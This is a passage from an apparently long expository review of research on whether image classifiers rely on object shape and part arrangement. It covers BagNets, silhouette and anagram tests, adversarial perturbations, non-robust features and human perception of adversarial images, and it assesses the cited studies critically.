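A sum is the same in any order, so moving the patches around changes nothing. Suppose the patches covering a wheel add 6 points to "bicycle", those covering the frame add 4, and those covering the saddle add 2. An assembled bicycle gets 6 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 18 points, and so does a dismantled one. Brendel and Bethge's own example is a picture of five unconnected wheels and nothing else. It would get 30 points, more than any real bicycle. (The patches overlap, so cutting up a photograph also creates new patches along the cuts. The result is exact only if the parts stay whole and have plain background between them.)

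BagNets nevertheless do well on ImageNet. In Geirhos and colleagues' measurements, top-5 accuracy was 70.0% with patches of 9 by 9 pixels, 80.3% with 17 by 17 and 86.4% with 33 by 33, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge give slightly higher figures for the two larger sizes. A patch of 33 by 33 pixels covers about 2% of the image.

Some of the useful patches don't show the object at all. The BagNets often identified a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

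These accuracies show that a classifier can get most of the way to a good ImageNet score without any information about how parts are arranged. A high score is therefore very weak evidence that a network uses the arrangement. But the accuracies don't show that ordinary networks ignore it.

Brendel and Bethge tested whether image classifiers depend on how an object's parts are arranged. They scrambled photographs with the technique that style transfer uses to copy a texture. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognize. But the method suits VGG-16 unusually well and doesn't work for ResNets or DenseNets, so nobody could run the same test on these better networks.

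They also blanked out small squares of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effects of blanking each square separately add up to the effect of blanking them all, as long as the squares are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for squares more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated further from this pattern, so a BagNet is a poorer model of them than of VGG-16.

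### Scrambled silhouettes

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) concluded in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* that networks trained on photographs develop a sensitivity to shape much like people's. Their networks labelled about 40% of silhouettes correctly, which would be hard to do without some information about shape.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, got a similar result but interpreted it differently. VGG-19's top five labels included the right one for 20 of 40 black silhouettes, but for only nine when the same silhouettes were red and three when they were outlines. For a bear silhouette whose contour was mostly straight lines, which warplanes have and real bears don't, the top five included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch". Baker and colleagues proposed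 that the network was using pieces of contour rather than the overall form.

Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had labelled correctly and rearranged their parts, keeping most of the local edges. The network still had the right label in its top five for five of the six. For the sixth, a shirt, it gave "sweatshirt". Ten students who saw each picture for one second named 23% of the rearranged objects, compared with 97% of intact ones. Baker and colleagues then gave the original six silhouettes sawtooth edges but kept their overall form. People had no difficulty recognising these, but the network failed.

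They concluded that such networks have "no access to global object shapes". Six pictures and one network are too little evidence for that claim, especially since the network had already succeeded on those pictures. The probability of the correct label was on average 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes than for the rearranged ones, so VGG-19 was sensitive to the rearrangement, but the top-five criterion hid this. The sawtooth result is also weak evidence, because jagged edges add misleading contours as well as removing the normal ones.

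Later work by the same group, summarised by Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, set local curvature against overall shape in a test with a clearer right answer. The experimenters trained networks to tell squares from circles, then showed them squares built from small curved pieces. The networks consistently classified these as circles, and they classified circles built from small corners as squares. AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 all behaved roughly this way. But the networks could separate the training shapes by local curvature alone, so their reliance on it doesn't show that they were unable to learn to use overall shape.

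#### Frankenstein animals

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, cut animal silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the bottom halves and rejoined them to the tops. These "Frankenstein" silhouettes keep nearly all the original contours, but the legs may point the wrong way for the head. They confused people but not networks, according to *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*, a trade-press summary by EEDesignIt.

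Flipping half of a symmetrical silhouette from left to right changes nothing, so the method fails for animals seen from the front. Flipping also leaves the arrangement within each half intact. A network that recognised a bear by the position of its ears on its head would therefore wrongly appear insensitive to configuration.

A more basic problem with all of these scrambled pictures is that the correct answer is unclear. A classifier has no label for a bear with its legs on backwards, and "bear" is probably the best one available, so a network that gives the original label hasn't clearly made a mistake. The comparison with people is still informative, because people did find the pictures harder. A better test would use pictures in which rearranging the parts produces a different object.

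### Object anagrams

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) made pictures of this kind for *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Each picture is a 4 by 4 grid of square pieces. For example, the same pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

A diffusion model generated a picture whose pieces show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. This kind of program starts with random noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it, guided by a text description. At each step, the program estimated the noise in the current picture, guided by a description of a wolf. It then shuffled the pieces into the other order and made a second estimate, guided by a description of an elephant. It rearranged the second estimate into the original order, added the two estimates together, and used the sum to remove some of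 the noise.

The set has 72 pairs and nine kinds of animal: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both animals correctly, and the share of pairs it gets right is its *Configural Shape Score*. Random guessing would get 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 of the pairs right, or about 1.2%. A model that ignored arrangement would score zero, because it would give both pictures the same label, which could be correct for only one.

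Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The table lists five of them with their top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from captioned images. DINOv2 learned from unlabeled images. One copy of the network received a small crop of a picture and was trained to match the output of another copy that received more of the picture.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
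|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16), trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | 75.0% | 77.8% |

The label-trained transformer and SigLIP are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but SigLIP got 56 pairs right and the label-trained transformer only 17. With 72 pairs, small differences could be luck, but this one is far too large. Doshi and colleagues repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, and the scores correlated with the original ones at 0.99. The best models scored nearly as well as people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second.

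So Baker and colleagues' 2018 conclusion doesn't apply to image models in general, and it is doubtful even for the older ones. ResNet-50 got 12 pairs right, while guessing would yield about one, which suggests that it uses arrangement to some extent.

Convolutional networks do seem able to represent arrangement. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) studied two networks trained to identify people. They either moved the eyes, nose or mouth in a photograph or replaced the eyes or mouth with someone else's. Both kinds of edit changed the networks' internal representations. Moving the features changed them more, though the comparison depends on how far the features are moved and how different the replacements are. A network that has to tell people apart has much more reason to learn the distances between parts than one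 that only has to separate elephants from teapots, because all faces have the same parts in roughly the same places.

#### Shape bias and the anagram score

Training on stylised images and adversarial training both greatly increase shape bias, but Doshi and colleagues found that neither did much for the Configural Shape Score. A third method, which passes on only the strongest responses in each layer, didn't do much for it either. This makes sense if these methods mainly weaken the influence of texture. A network can stop mistaking a cat with elephant-skin texture for an elephant without learning where a cat's ears go.

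Across all the models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Doshi and colleagues did not use the ordinary shape bias here. They used a version that also penalises a model for failing to recognise the shape:

corrected shape bias = √(*n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ)) × √(*n*ₛ / *N*)

where *N* is the number of trials. Kim and colleagues' two imaginary models, which both have an ordinary shape bias of 80%, get 25% and 80% by this formula. Even after this improvement, then, cue-conflict images don't tell us very well whether a model can use configuration.

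The Configural Shape Score also predicted several other results better than the corrected shape bias did. For example, its correlation with accuracy on noisy images was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the corrected shape bias. The statistical test behind this comparison treats the 86 models as independent, but many are different sizes of the same design, including eight versions of DINOv2, so the real uncertainty is larger than the published significance levels suggest.

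#### Other ways to solve an anagram

Rearranging the pieces also changes the contours where they meet, so a model could in principle tell the wolf from the elephant by those contours without learning anything about the whole animal. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets, whose patches can span a join but little more. BagNets with patches of 9, 17 and 33 pixels scored 2.8%, 1.4% and 5.5%, or two, one and four pairs out of 72.

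This rules out small details at the joins, but not medium-sized cues. Each piece is 64 pixels wide, so a model that can use a region 100 pixels across might recognise a trunk attached to a head without using the rest of the elephant. A high score shows that a model combines information across more than 33 pixels, but not that it represents the arrangement of the whole animal.

The pictures may also favour some models. They were generated from a text description that included "simple black paint texture" and a grey background, and few photographs in ImageNet look like that. Models trained on captioned images from the web have probably seen more paintings. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models can name single anagram pictures, so the style alone can't explain their low scores. That is reasonable, but the style could still account for part of the gap. The set is also limited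 to arrangements that the diffusion model can paint, and its nine kinds of animal are a small sample of objects.

A low score is also weak evidence of how a model labels ordinary photographs, which also contain surface and local shape cues. People hardly need the overall arrangement in photographs. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, shuffling a photograph's nine tiles hardly affected them. The students who saw Baker and colleagues' rearranged silhouettes did so badly because a silhouette has few other cues.

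### How the high-scoring models do it

Doshi and colleagues blocked attention between chosen patches in DINOv2, a vision transformer that divides the picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. In one layer at a time, they let each patch receive information only from patches at most one or two steps away. The anagram score fell sharply when they restricted the middle layers and much less when they restricted early or late ones. When they instead allowed only distant patches, the score changed little or not at all. The label-trained transformer depended less on distant patches.

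Doshi and colleagues infer that long-range attention is both necessary and sufficient for a high score. The evidence that it is necessary is good. The evidence that it is sufficient is weaker, because the two edits blocked very different amounts of the picture. A patch in the middle of the grid has only 13 patches within two steps, counting itself, so blocking the distant patches cuts it off from about 95% of the picture, while blocking the nearby ones cuts it off from about 5%. It isn't surprising that the second edit did less damage. An anagram piece is also between four and five patches wide, so some of the blocked "long-range" connections ran within a single piece.

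They also compared the models' internal representations of pairs of pictures. In EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring model trained with captions, two pictures made of the same pieces had very similar representations in the early layers. By the last layers, the shared pieces made no difference, and pictures of the same animal had the most similar representations. In ResNet-50, the shared pieces mattered more than the animal in every layer.

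It is less clear why the models differ. Doshi and colleagues credit training methods that require a small part of a picture to agree with the whole, as in DINOv2, or with a caption describing the whole, as in SigLIP. But SigLIP and the label-trained transformer differ in their training images as well as their training method, so comparing them can't show which caused the difference.

One of their own results suggests another explanation, which is how the network encodes position. Attention alone does not depend on where patches are, so designers have to supply the positions. The standard label-trained transformer learns a separate list of numbers for each location and adds it to the patch at the start. With *rotary position encoding*, the influence of one patch on another depends on the distance and direction between them. A label-trained transformer with rotary encoding scored 51.4%, compared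 with 23.6% for the standard one. If the two were otherwise trained alike, changing the position encoding closed about half of the gap to SigLIP without captions.

In a conference abstract, *When Models See Wholes*, the same group (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) separated the information about position inside the models from the information about content and followed both from layer to layer. In high-scoring models, the layout of the positions stayed intact into the deeper layers, while attention changed the content of each patch according to its surroundings. This account would predict the higher score of the transformer with rotary encoding, because rotary encoding supplies the positions again in every layer instead of once at the start.

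## Small pixel changes and the patterns behind them

A cat with elephant skin is visibly altered, but researchers can also change a network's answer with edits so small that the picture looks the same as before. After one such edit, a network labels a picture of a school bus "ostrich".

An experiment from 2019 suggests that some of the tiny edits that fool image classifiers contain patterns that help to identify objects in ordinary photographs. A network that responds to these patterns may have learned something true about photographs that people don't notice, so misclassifying an edited picture of a school bus doesn't necessarily mean that it never learned what a school bus looks like.

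### Adversarial perturbations

A network receives an image as a list of numbers *x*, one for each colour value of each pixel. Suppose that the reference label is *y* and that the network gets it right. A *perturbation adversarial example* is an altered image *x* + *δ* that meets three conditions:

- The change is small: ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*, where ‖*δ*‖ measures the size of the change and *ε* is a limit that the tester sets beforehand.
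- The network's answer for *x* + *δ* is no longer *y*.
- The reference label for *x* + *δ* is still *y*.

A computer can check the size of the change and the network's answer, but the reference label depends on people, and researchers usually assume that it stays the same. For example, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the original image. This assumption fails if the limit on the size of the change is so high that a permitted edit can change the object itself.

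Two common measures of the change are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the ℓ₂ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If the ℓ₂ limit is 0.5 and the change is spread evenly, each number can change by up to 0.5 / √3072, or about 0.009, which is roughly two steps on the usual colour scale from 0 to 255.

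The direction of the change matters much more than its size. To find a suitable direction, the software runs something like training with the roles exchanged. It keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels, so as to raise the probability of a chosen wrong label *t*:

minimise −ln *p*ₜ(*x* + *δ*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

The attack, called projected gradient descent, changes the image in many small steps. Whenever a step goes past the limit, the attack moves the image back within it.

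In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described images altered slightly to change a network's answer. They found that these images often change the answers of other networks too, even ones with a different design or different training images. In the best-known example, from 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda so that a network labelled it "gibbon". The change was less than 1/255 of the colour range, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

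In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced a different kind of image, one that contains no object. They used a program that imitates evolution to alter patterns until a network labelled them as familiar things. The network labelled a set of diagonal red lines a "baseball" and something like television static an "armadillo". These pictures have no reference label, so they are not perturbation adversarial examples, though writers often discuss the two together.

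### Faults or patterns

Adversarial examples are often explained as faults in the function that the network has fitted to its data. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to networks behaving almost linearly over short distances. Suppose that a network multiplied each of the 150,528 colour values in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and added up the results. Changing every value by 1/255 in the direction of its weight would move the total by about 5.9, whereas choosing the directions at random would typically move it by only 0.015. On this account, the altered pixels needn't have anything to do with the object that the network mistakenly identifies.

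*Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images*, which compares networks with the human brain, lists other suspected faults, including boundaries between classes that curve sharply in places. Tanay and Griffin suggested overfitting, with boundaries that happen to pass very close to the training images. Ilyas and colleagues object that near-linearity can't fully explain adversarial examples, because some work where the network is far from linear, and less linear networks are not more robust.

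One explanation is that small pixel changes can alter a network's answer because the network has learned a real pattern. If photographs of cats contain a faint pattern that photographs of dogs lack, the network will learn to use it, and adding that pattern to a photograph of a dog can then change the answer to "cat".

If the edit exploits a fault in one network, it contains no information about cats in general. But if it adds a real pattern, another network should be able to learn to recognise cats from it.

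### Filtering out fine detail

Researchers had looked for such patterns before anyone ran that test. One method uses the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and colour, and high-frequency waves the fine detail. Most of the content of a natural photograph is in the low and middle frequencies, so researchers can delete many of the waves and still leave the object recognisable.

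Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, made two filtered copies of CIFAR-10. They removed the high frequencies from one copy and about a tenth of all frequencies, chosen at random but the same for every picture, from the other. They trained a 200-layer network on the original and on each copy, then tested each trained network on all three versions. The table gives the error rates.

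| Training images | Error, unfiltered | Error, high frequencies removed | Error, random frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| High frequencies removed | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random frequencies removed | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three kinds | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

A network can do well without the high frequencies. The one trained without them had an error rate only about one percentage point higher on ordinary photographs than the standard network. But the standard network made more than four times as many errors on photographs with the high frequencies removed as on ordinary ones. Making the network deeper barely helped. The gap in error rates was 20 percentage points with 92 layers and 18 with 200. The effect was similar but smaller on photographs of house numbers, where the error rate rose from 1.9% to 8.3%.

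Jo and Bengio took this as evidence that networks learn surface statistics and not high-level abstractions. The first claim is well supported. But the standard network still correctly labelled 77% of the pictures with high frequencies removed, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned a good deal that survives the filter. The filters also left visible artefacts, which may have caused some of the errors. Jo and Bengio used sample pictures to show that the objects stay recognisable, but didn't measure how well people recognise them.

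The network trained on all three kinds of image did well on all of them. Jo and Bengio suspect that it had only become superficially tolerant of different image statistics. They may be right, but a network that had learned the objects would get the same scores.

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Wang, Wu and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 photograph into a low-frequency and a high-frequency picture. To people, the low-frequency picture looks almost like the original, while the high-frequency one is barely visible. The paper includes eight photographs for which a network labeled the high-frequency picture correctly and the low-frequency picture incorrectly.

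They chose these examples for effect, and their own measurements suggest that such cases are not typical. They trained networks on either the low or the high frequencies and tested them on complete photographs. With the dividing line at the same place as in the eight examples, the networks trained on low frequencies reached 75% accuracy and those trained on high frequencies reached 10%, which is no better than guessing. With the line much lower, so that the "high" part included more of the picture, the figures were 62% and 20%. This test may underestimate how useful the high frequencies are, because complete photographs look so unlike the pictures these networks had trained on. Still, it gives little reason to think that networks can identify objects from high frequencies alone.

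Wang and colleagues also tried to make a network ignore high frequencies by smoothing the filters in its first layer. The table compares this with adversarial training under attacks that change each colour value by up to 3% of its range.

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 0.3% |
| Standard, with strongly smoothed filters | 63.1% | 8.6% |
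| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% |

Smoothing reduced accuracy more than adversarial training did and gave much less protection. So the patterns that adversarial perturbations exploit are probably not just fine detail, and a frequency filter can't isolate them.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues sort useful features, those for which *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero on average, by what an adversary can do to them. A useful feature is *robust* if the average stays above zero when an adversary changes every image in the worst permitted way:

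average of [ min over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) ] > 0

If the worst permitted change brings the average below zero, the feature is *non-robust*. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but an adversary can make it predict the wrong class.

A feature can be very useful yet fragile. Suppose a classifier tells cats (+1) from dogs (−1) by two independent measurements. A bold pattern averages +1 in cats and −1 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A faint pattern averages +0.1 in cats and −0.1 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The faint pattern is ten times weaker but also varies ten times less, so the two measurements separate cats from dogs equally well. After the rescaling that Ilyas and colleagues use, each has a usefulness of 0.71.

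If an adversary can change either measurement by up to 0.3, the usefulness of the bold pattern falls to 0.49 and that of the faint pattern to −1.41. The bold pattern is therefore robust and the faint one non-robust.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model of this kind, in which the measurements in each class follow a bell curve. The most accurate classifier gives each measurement a weight equal to its average divided by its variance, which in the example is 1 for the bold pattern and 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 for the faint one. A typical cat then scores

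1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2

and any score above zero means "cat". If the adversary lowers the faint pattern by 0.3, the score becomes 1 × 1 + 10 × (−0.2) = −1, and the answer changes to "dog". Lowering the bold pattern by the same amount leaves a score of 1.7. There is no fault in this classifier, which is the best possible one for ordinary images. It is vulnerable because a change that is tiny in pixels is large compared with how much the faint pattern normally varies.

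### Training on the wrong labels

Whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features is a separate question, and Ilyas and colleagues tested it as follows.

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They gave each training photograph a new label. In one version they drew the label at random, and in another they used a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list, so that all cats became "deer".
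3. They altered each photograph slightly, within an ℓ₂ limit of 0.5, until the network gave the new label.
4. They trained a second network from scratch on the altered photographs with their new labels.
5. They tested this second network on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

To a person, the second network's training images look mislabelled, such as cats labelled "deer". Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with ImageNet photographs in nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test photographs.

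| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels moved by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret because CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so guessing would get 10%. In the ImageNet version, 118 of the 203 original categories are dogs, so a network that tended to predict "dog" could score well if dogs made up the same share of the test photographs.

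The second network beat guessing on ordinary test photographs, so it must have learned something that goes with the right labels in such photographs. It can't have learned this from the visible animals in its training images. When the labels were random, the visible animal had no connection to the label. Under the fixed rule, the animal was matched to the wrong label, so a network that learned from it would call every cat a deer and score close to zero.

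The training pictures labelled "deer" therefore shared with real deer only what the small alterations had added. Learning these alterations helped the second network identify unaltered deer, so they must contain patterns that occur in real photographs of deer, rather than merely exploit a fault in the first network. The first network must also use these patterns, because adding them changed its answers.

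A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports this. They made the alterations again with an adversarially trained network, which should make little use of non-robust features. A network trained on the resulting images with the fixed-rule labels classified only 5.8% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, and gave 65.5% of them the label the rule would assign, such as "deer" for a cat. With alterations from the standard network, the figures were 43.7% and 16.2%. So a network does learn the misleading visible features when the alterations contain no better features to learn.

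In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training set. For each photograph, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same internal activations for both. They then trained a new network on the adjusted pictures in the ordinary way. It labelled 85% of unaltered test photographs correctly and 48% under a weak attack (an ℓ₂ limit of 0.25), where a standard network got 4%. At a limit of 0.5 it got 22%, compared with 0% for a standard network and 71% for an adversarially trained one. The training method had not changed, so some of the vulnerability must come from the training photographs.

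The same idea explains why adversarial examples made for one network often work on others. Networks trained on similar photographs learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. When the same designs were trained normally instead, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often misled those that had learned most from the fixed-rule images. This is what their explanation predicts, though five designs are a small sample.

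### Objections to the feature account

In 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a discussion of the paper. One contributor, Nakkiran, constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary photographs. Some adversarial examples therefore contain no useful features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. Their claim that non-robust features cause adversarial examples does not rule out other causes.

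Another contributor, Goh, pointed out that the alterations could also add a trace of robust features, such as a faintly visible outline of a deer. He found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. The control experiment suggests something similar, since alterations from the adversarially trained network, combined with random labels, gave 25% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing. The fixed-rule version is a better test because the visible features in its images, as a whole, still point to the wrong class. Its 44% accuracy is therefore the safer figure to quote.

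Goh also showed that the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too loose. If a useless but easily altered quantity is added to a robust feature, the result meets the definition, even though all of its usefulness comes from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues reply that such features could not have produced their results, because a network that learned only the useless part would fail on ordinary photographs. The reply seems right, but it means that the experiment supports their conclusion better than the definition does.

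*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than non-robust features. A changed label alone isn't enough to tell which kind a given example is. Ilyas and colleagues' method can detect useful patterns in a large set of altered images, but it can't determine whether a single altered panda image is a bug.

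*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes faint patterns that are artefacts of the dataset from those that look meaningless alone but are entangled with the features people use. A trace left by a particular camera would be an artefact, while the finest structure of fur would be closely tied to something visible. The paper argues that non-robust features are often more interpretable than the perturbations make them look. If so, a network that uses them may be closer to using the object than it appears.

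Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) present contrary evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They tested whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without labels, including networks that match different views of the same picture, networks that fill in hidden parts of a picture, and diffusion models. Non-robust features were of little use to these networks, while robust features transferred well. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and "not really useful".

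The disagreement is partly about what "useful" means. For Ilyas and colleagues, a pattern is useful if it correlates with the labels, and that correlation exists in the photographs whether or not a given learning method picks it up. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with that correlation, but they suggest that someone who wanted to describe what is in a picture, and not only predict its label, would have little reason to include these patterns. Li and colleagues also found that networks trained without labels, on data containing only robust features, were still largely vulnerable to a strong attack, so removing non-robust features from the data does not always make a network robust.

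### Human responses to adversarial images

All of this assumes that people don't respond to the same patterns, but several experiments suggest that people sometimes respond to adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use the patterns if they could recognise them.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed adversarial images to 1,800 people online, with 400 people in the last task in the table and 200 in each of the others. Most tasks asked people to guess which label a machine had given the image. In the simplest task, people chose between the machine's label and a random one, and picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

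| Images | Task | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 evolved patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| The same 48 | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| The same 48 | Guess the machine's label from a list of 48 | 88% | 79% |
| The same 48 | Answer "What is this?" from the same list | 90% | 81% |
| 8 images like television static | Find the image that matches a label | 81% | 100% |
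| 100 altered handwritten digits | Guess which wrong digit the machine gave | 89% | 73% |
| 22 photographs with an altered corner | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
| 106 computer-generated objects with an altered surface | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

The percentages are less impressive than they look because they count everyone who did better than chance, however slightly. Most of the images also have plainly visible alterations. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could find a gibbon in the altered panda. They add that such a failure may reflect the limits of the eye, or even of the screen, and may have little to do with how people recognise objects.

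*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reanalyses these results and finds that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. It attributes the remaining agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, helped by the short lists of answers. In five new experiments that controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell nearly to chance.

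Zhou and Firestone had partly anticipated the point about colour by having people choose between the machine's top two labels. For a round golden blob these were "bagel" and "pretzel", which have much the same colour. But people agreed with the machine on fewer images in that task. Zhou and Firestone also concede that people probably didn't recognise most of the pictures in the ordinary sense. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one, and the output of a classifier that must always choose a label can't show that difference.

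#### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues altered real photographs from three pairs of classes (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage) and tested whether people misclassified them. To find alterations that might fool people, they optimised each one against ten networks at once and added a layer to the front of each network to blur the image roughly as the eye does. The alterations changed every pixel by up to 32 steps out of 255, which is visible and more than 30 times the change to the panda.

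Thirty-eight people viewed pictures and pressed one of two buttons for each. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of a high-contrast random pattern. Some pictures were adversarial, some were unaltered, and some had the adversarial alteration added upside down, which degrades the picture about as much but no longer matches the alteration to the object. The table shows how many people were less accurate with the adversarial pictures than with the unaltered ones, and how many were less accurate than with the upside-down alterations.

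| Pair | People tested | Less accurate than with unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with upside-down alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The comparison with upside-down alterations matters more, since any visible noise might cause errors. If the adversarial pattern had no special effect, about half of the people in each row should have done worse with it, but about two thirds did. The difference in accuracy was highly significant for the pets and vegetables and borderline for the spiders and snakes (*p* = 0.05).

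In another condition, both answers were wrong. For example, people might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that the experimenters had altered towards "dog". In all three groups, people chose the targeted class significantly more often than half the time. Poor picture quality can't explain this, so the alterations must have contained something that people associate with the target.

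The effect on networks was much greater. In 57% to 89% of cases, the adversarial alterations changed the answers of two networks that hadn't been used to make them, while the upside-down alterations changed fewer than 1.5% of answers. Elsayed and colleagues report that people with unlimited viewing time generally weren't misled, though their evidence for this is mostly informal.

Several members of the same team later studied less conspicuous changes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that these affect people as well. People therefore respond to some adversarial patterns, but much more weakly than networks do, and an ordinary person still sees the altered school bus as a school bus.

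### Training against perturbations

Adversarial training is the usual way to stop a network from relying on these patterns. In Ilyas and colleagues' model, it has the same effect as treating every measurement as noisier than it is. This hardly changes the weight of the bold pattern, which varies a lot anyway, but greatly reduces the weight of the faint one.

Adversarial training should reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs somewhat, because the faint pattern was useful. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, measured this loss for three networks. For ResNet-50, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0.4% to 36%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76% to 58%.

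They then compared the two ResNet-50s on altered versions of photographs that both had labelled correctly.

| Test images | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced to pure black and white | 17% | 54% |
| Silhouettes | 4% | 22% |
| Cut into tiles and shuffled | 58% | 34% |
| Noise, blur, fog and similar damage | 57% | 49% |

The adversarially trained network did better when surface detail was missing and worse when the shape was broken up, which suggests that it relies more on shape. However, Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training makes a ResNet-50 slightly worse at recognising contour drawings, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The findings may differ partly because Chen and colleagues used only photographs that both networks labelled correctly, which excluded the many that the network got wrong because of adversarial training.

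Chen and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have more units that respond to simple colours and textures and fewer that respond to objects. They also report that the filters become smoother, which would block fine noise. The filters of AlexNet and GoogLeNet clearly did, but by their own measure those of ResNet-50 became slightly rougher on average. A network can evidently become more robust, and rely more on shape when cues conflict, without gaining more detectors for whole objects.

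These accuracies are from 2020 and don't describe the best defended networks of 2026, but researchers are still investigating the causes of the vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, from January 2026, distinguishes non-robust features from bugs, which implies that a defence against one may leave the other in place.

### Tiny edits and evidence about objects

The classifier with two measurements shows that a changed label is weak evidence about whether a classifier has learned objects. For a typical cat, the bold pattern and the faint pattern each contributed 1 to the score. After the adversary's edit, the faint pattern contributed −2 and the label changed to "dog", but the bold pattern still contributed 1 in favour of "cat". A tester who recorded only the label could not tell that the classifier still had its information about the visible animal, which supplied half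 of its evidence for a typical cat.

When a small perturbation changes a network's answer but people still see the same object, the network must be responding to something that people ignore or hardly use. This could be a real pattern or a fault in the fitted function. In either case, the network may still have features of the object. Testing for those features requires removing the faint patterns and seeing what the network can still do, as Jo and Bengio did in part with their filters, or examining its internal activations.

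A network that resists small perturbations does not necessarily recognise objects. A green pasture is a robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, because changing each pixel value by two steps out of 255 will not turn it into a desert. A classifier that labels every green landscape "cow" would therefore resist such changes very well.

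## Changing the object while the cues stay

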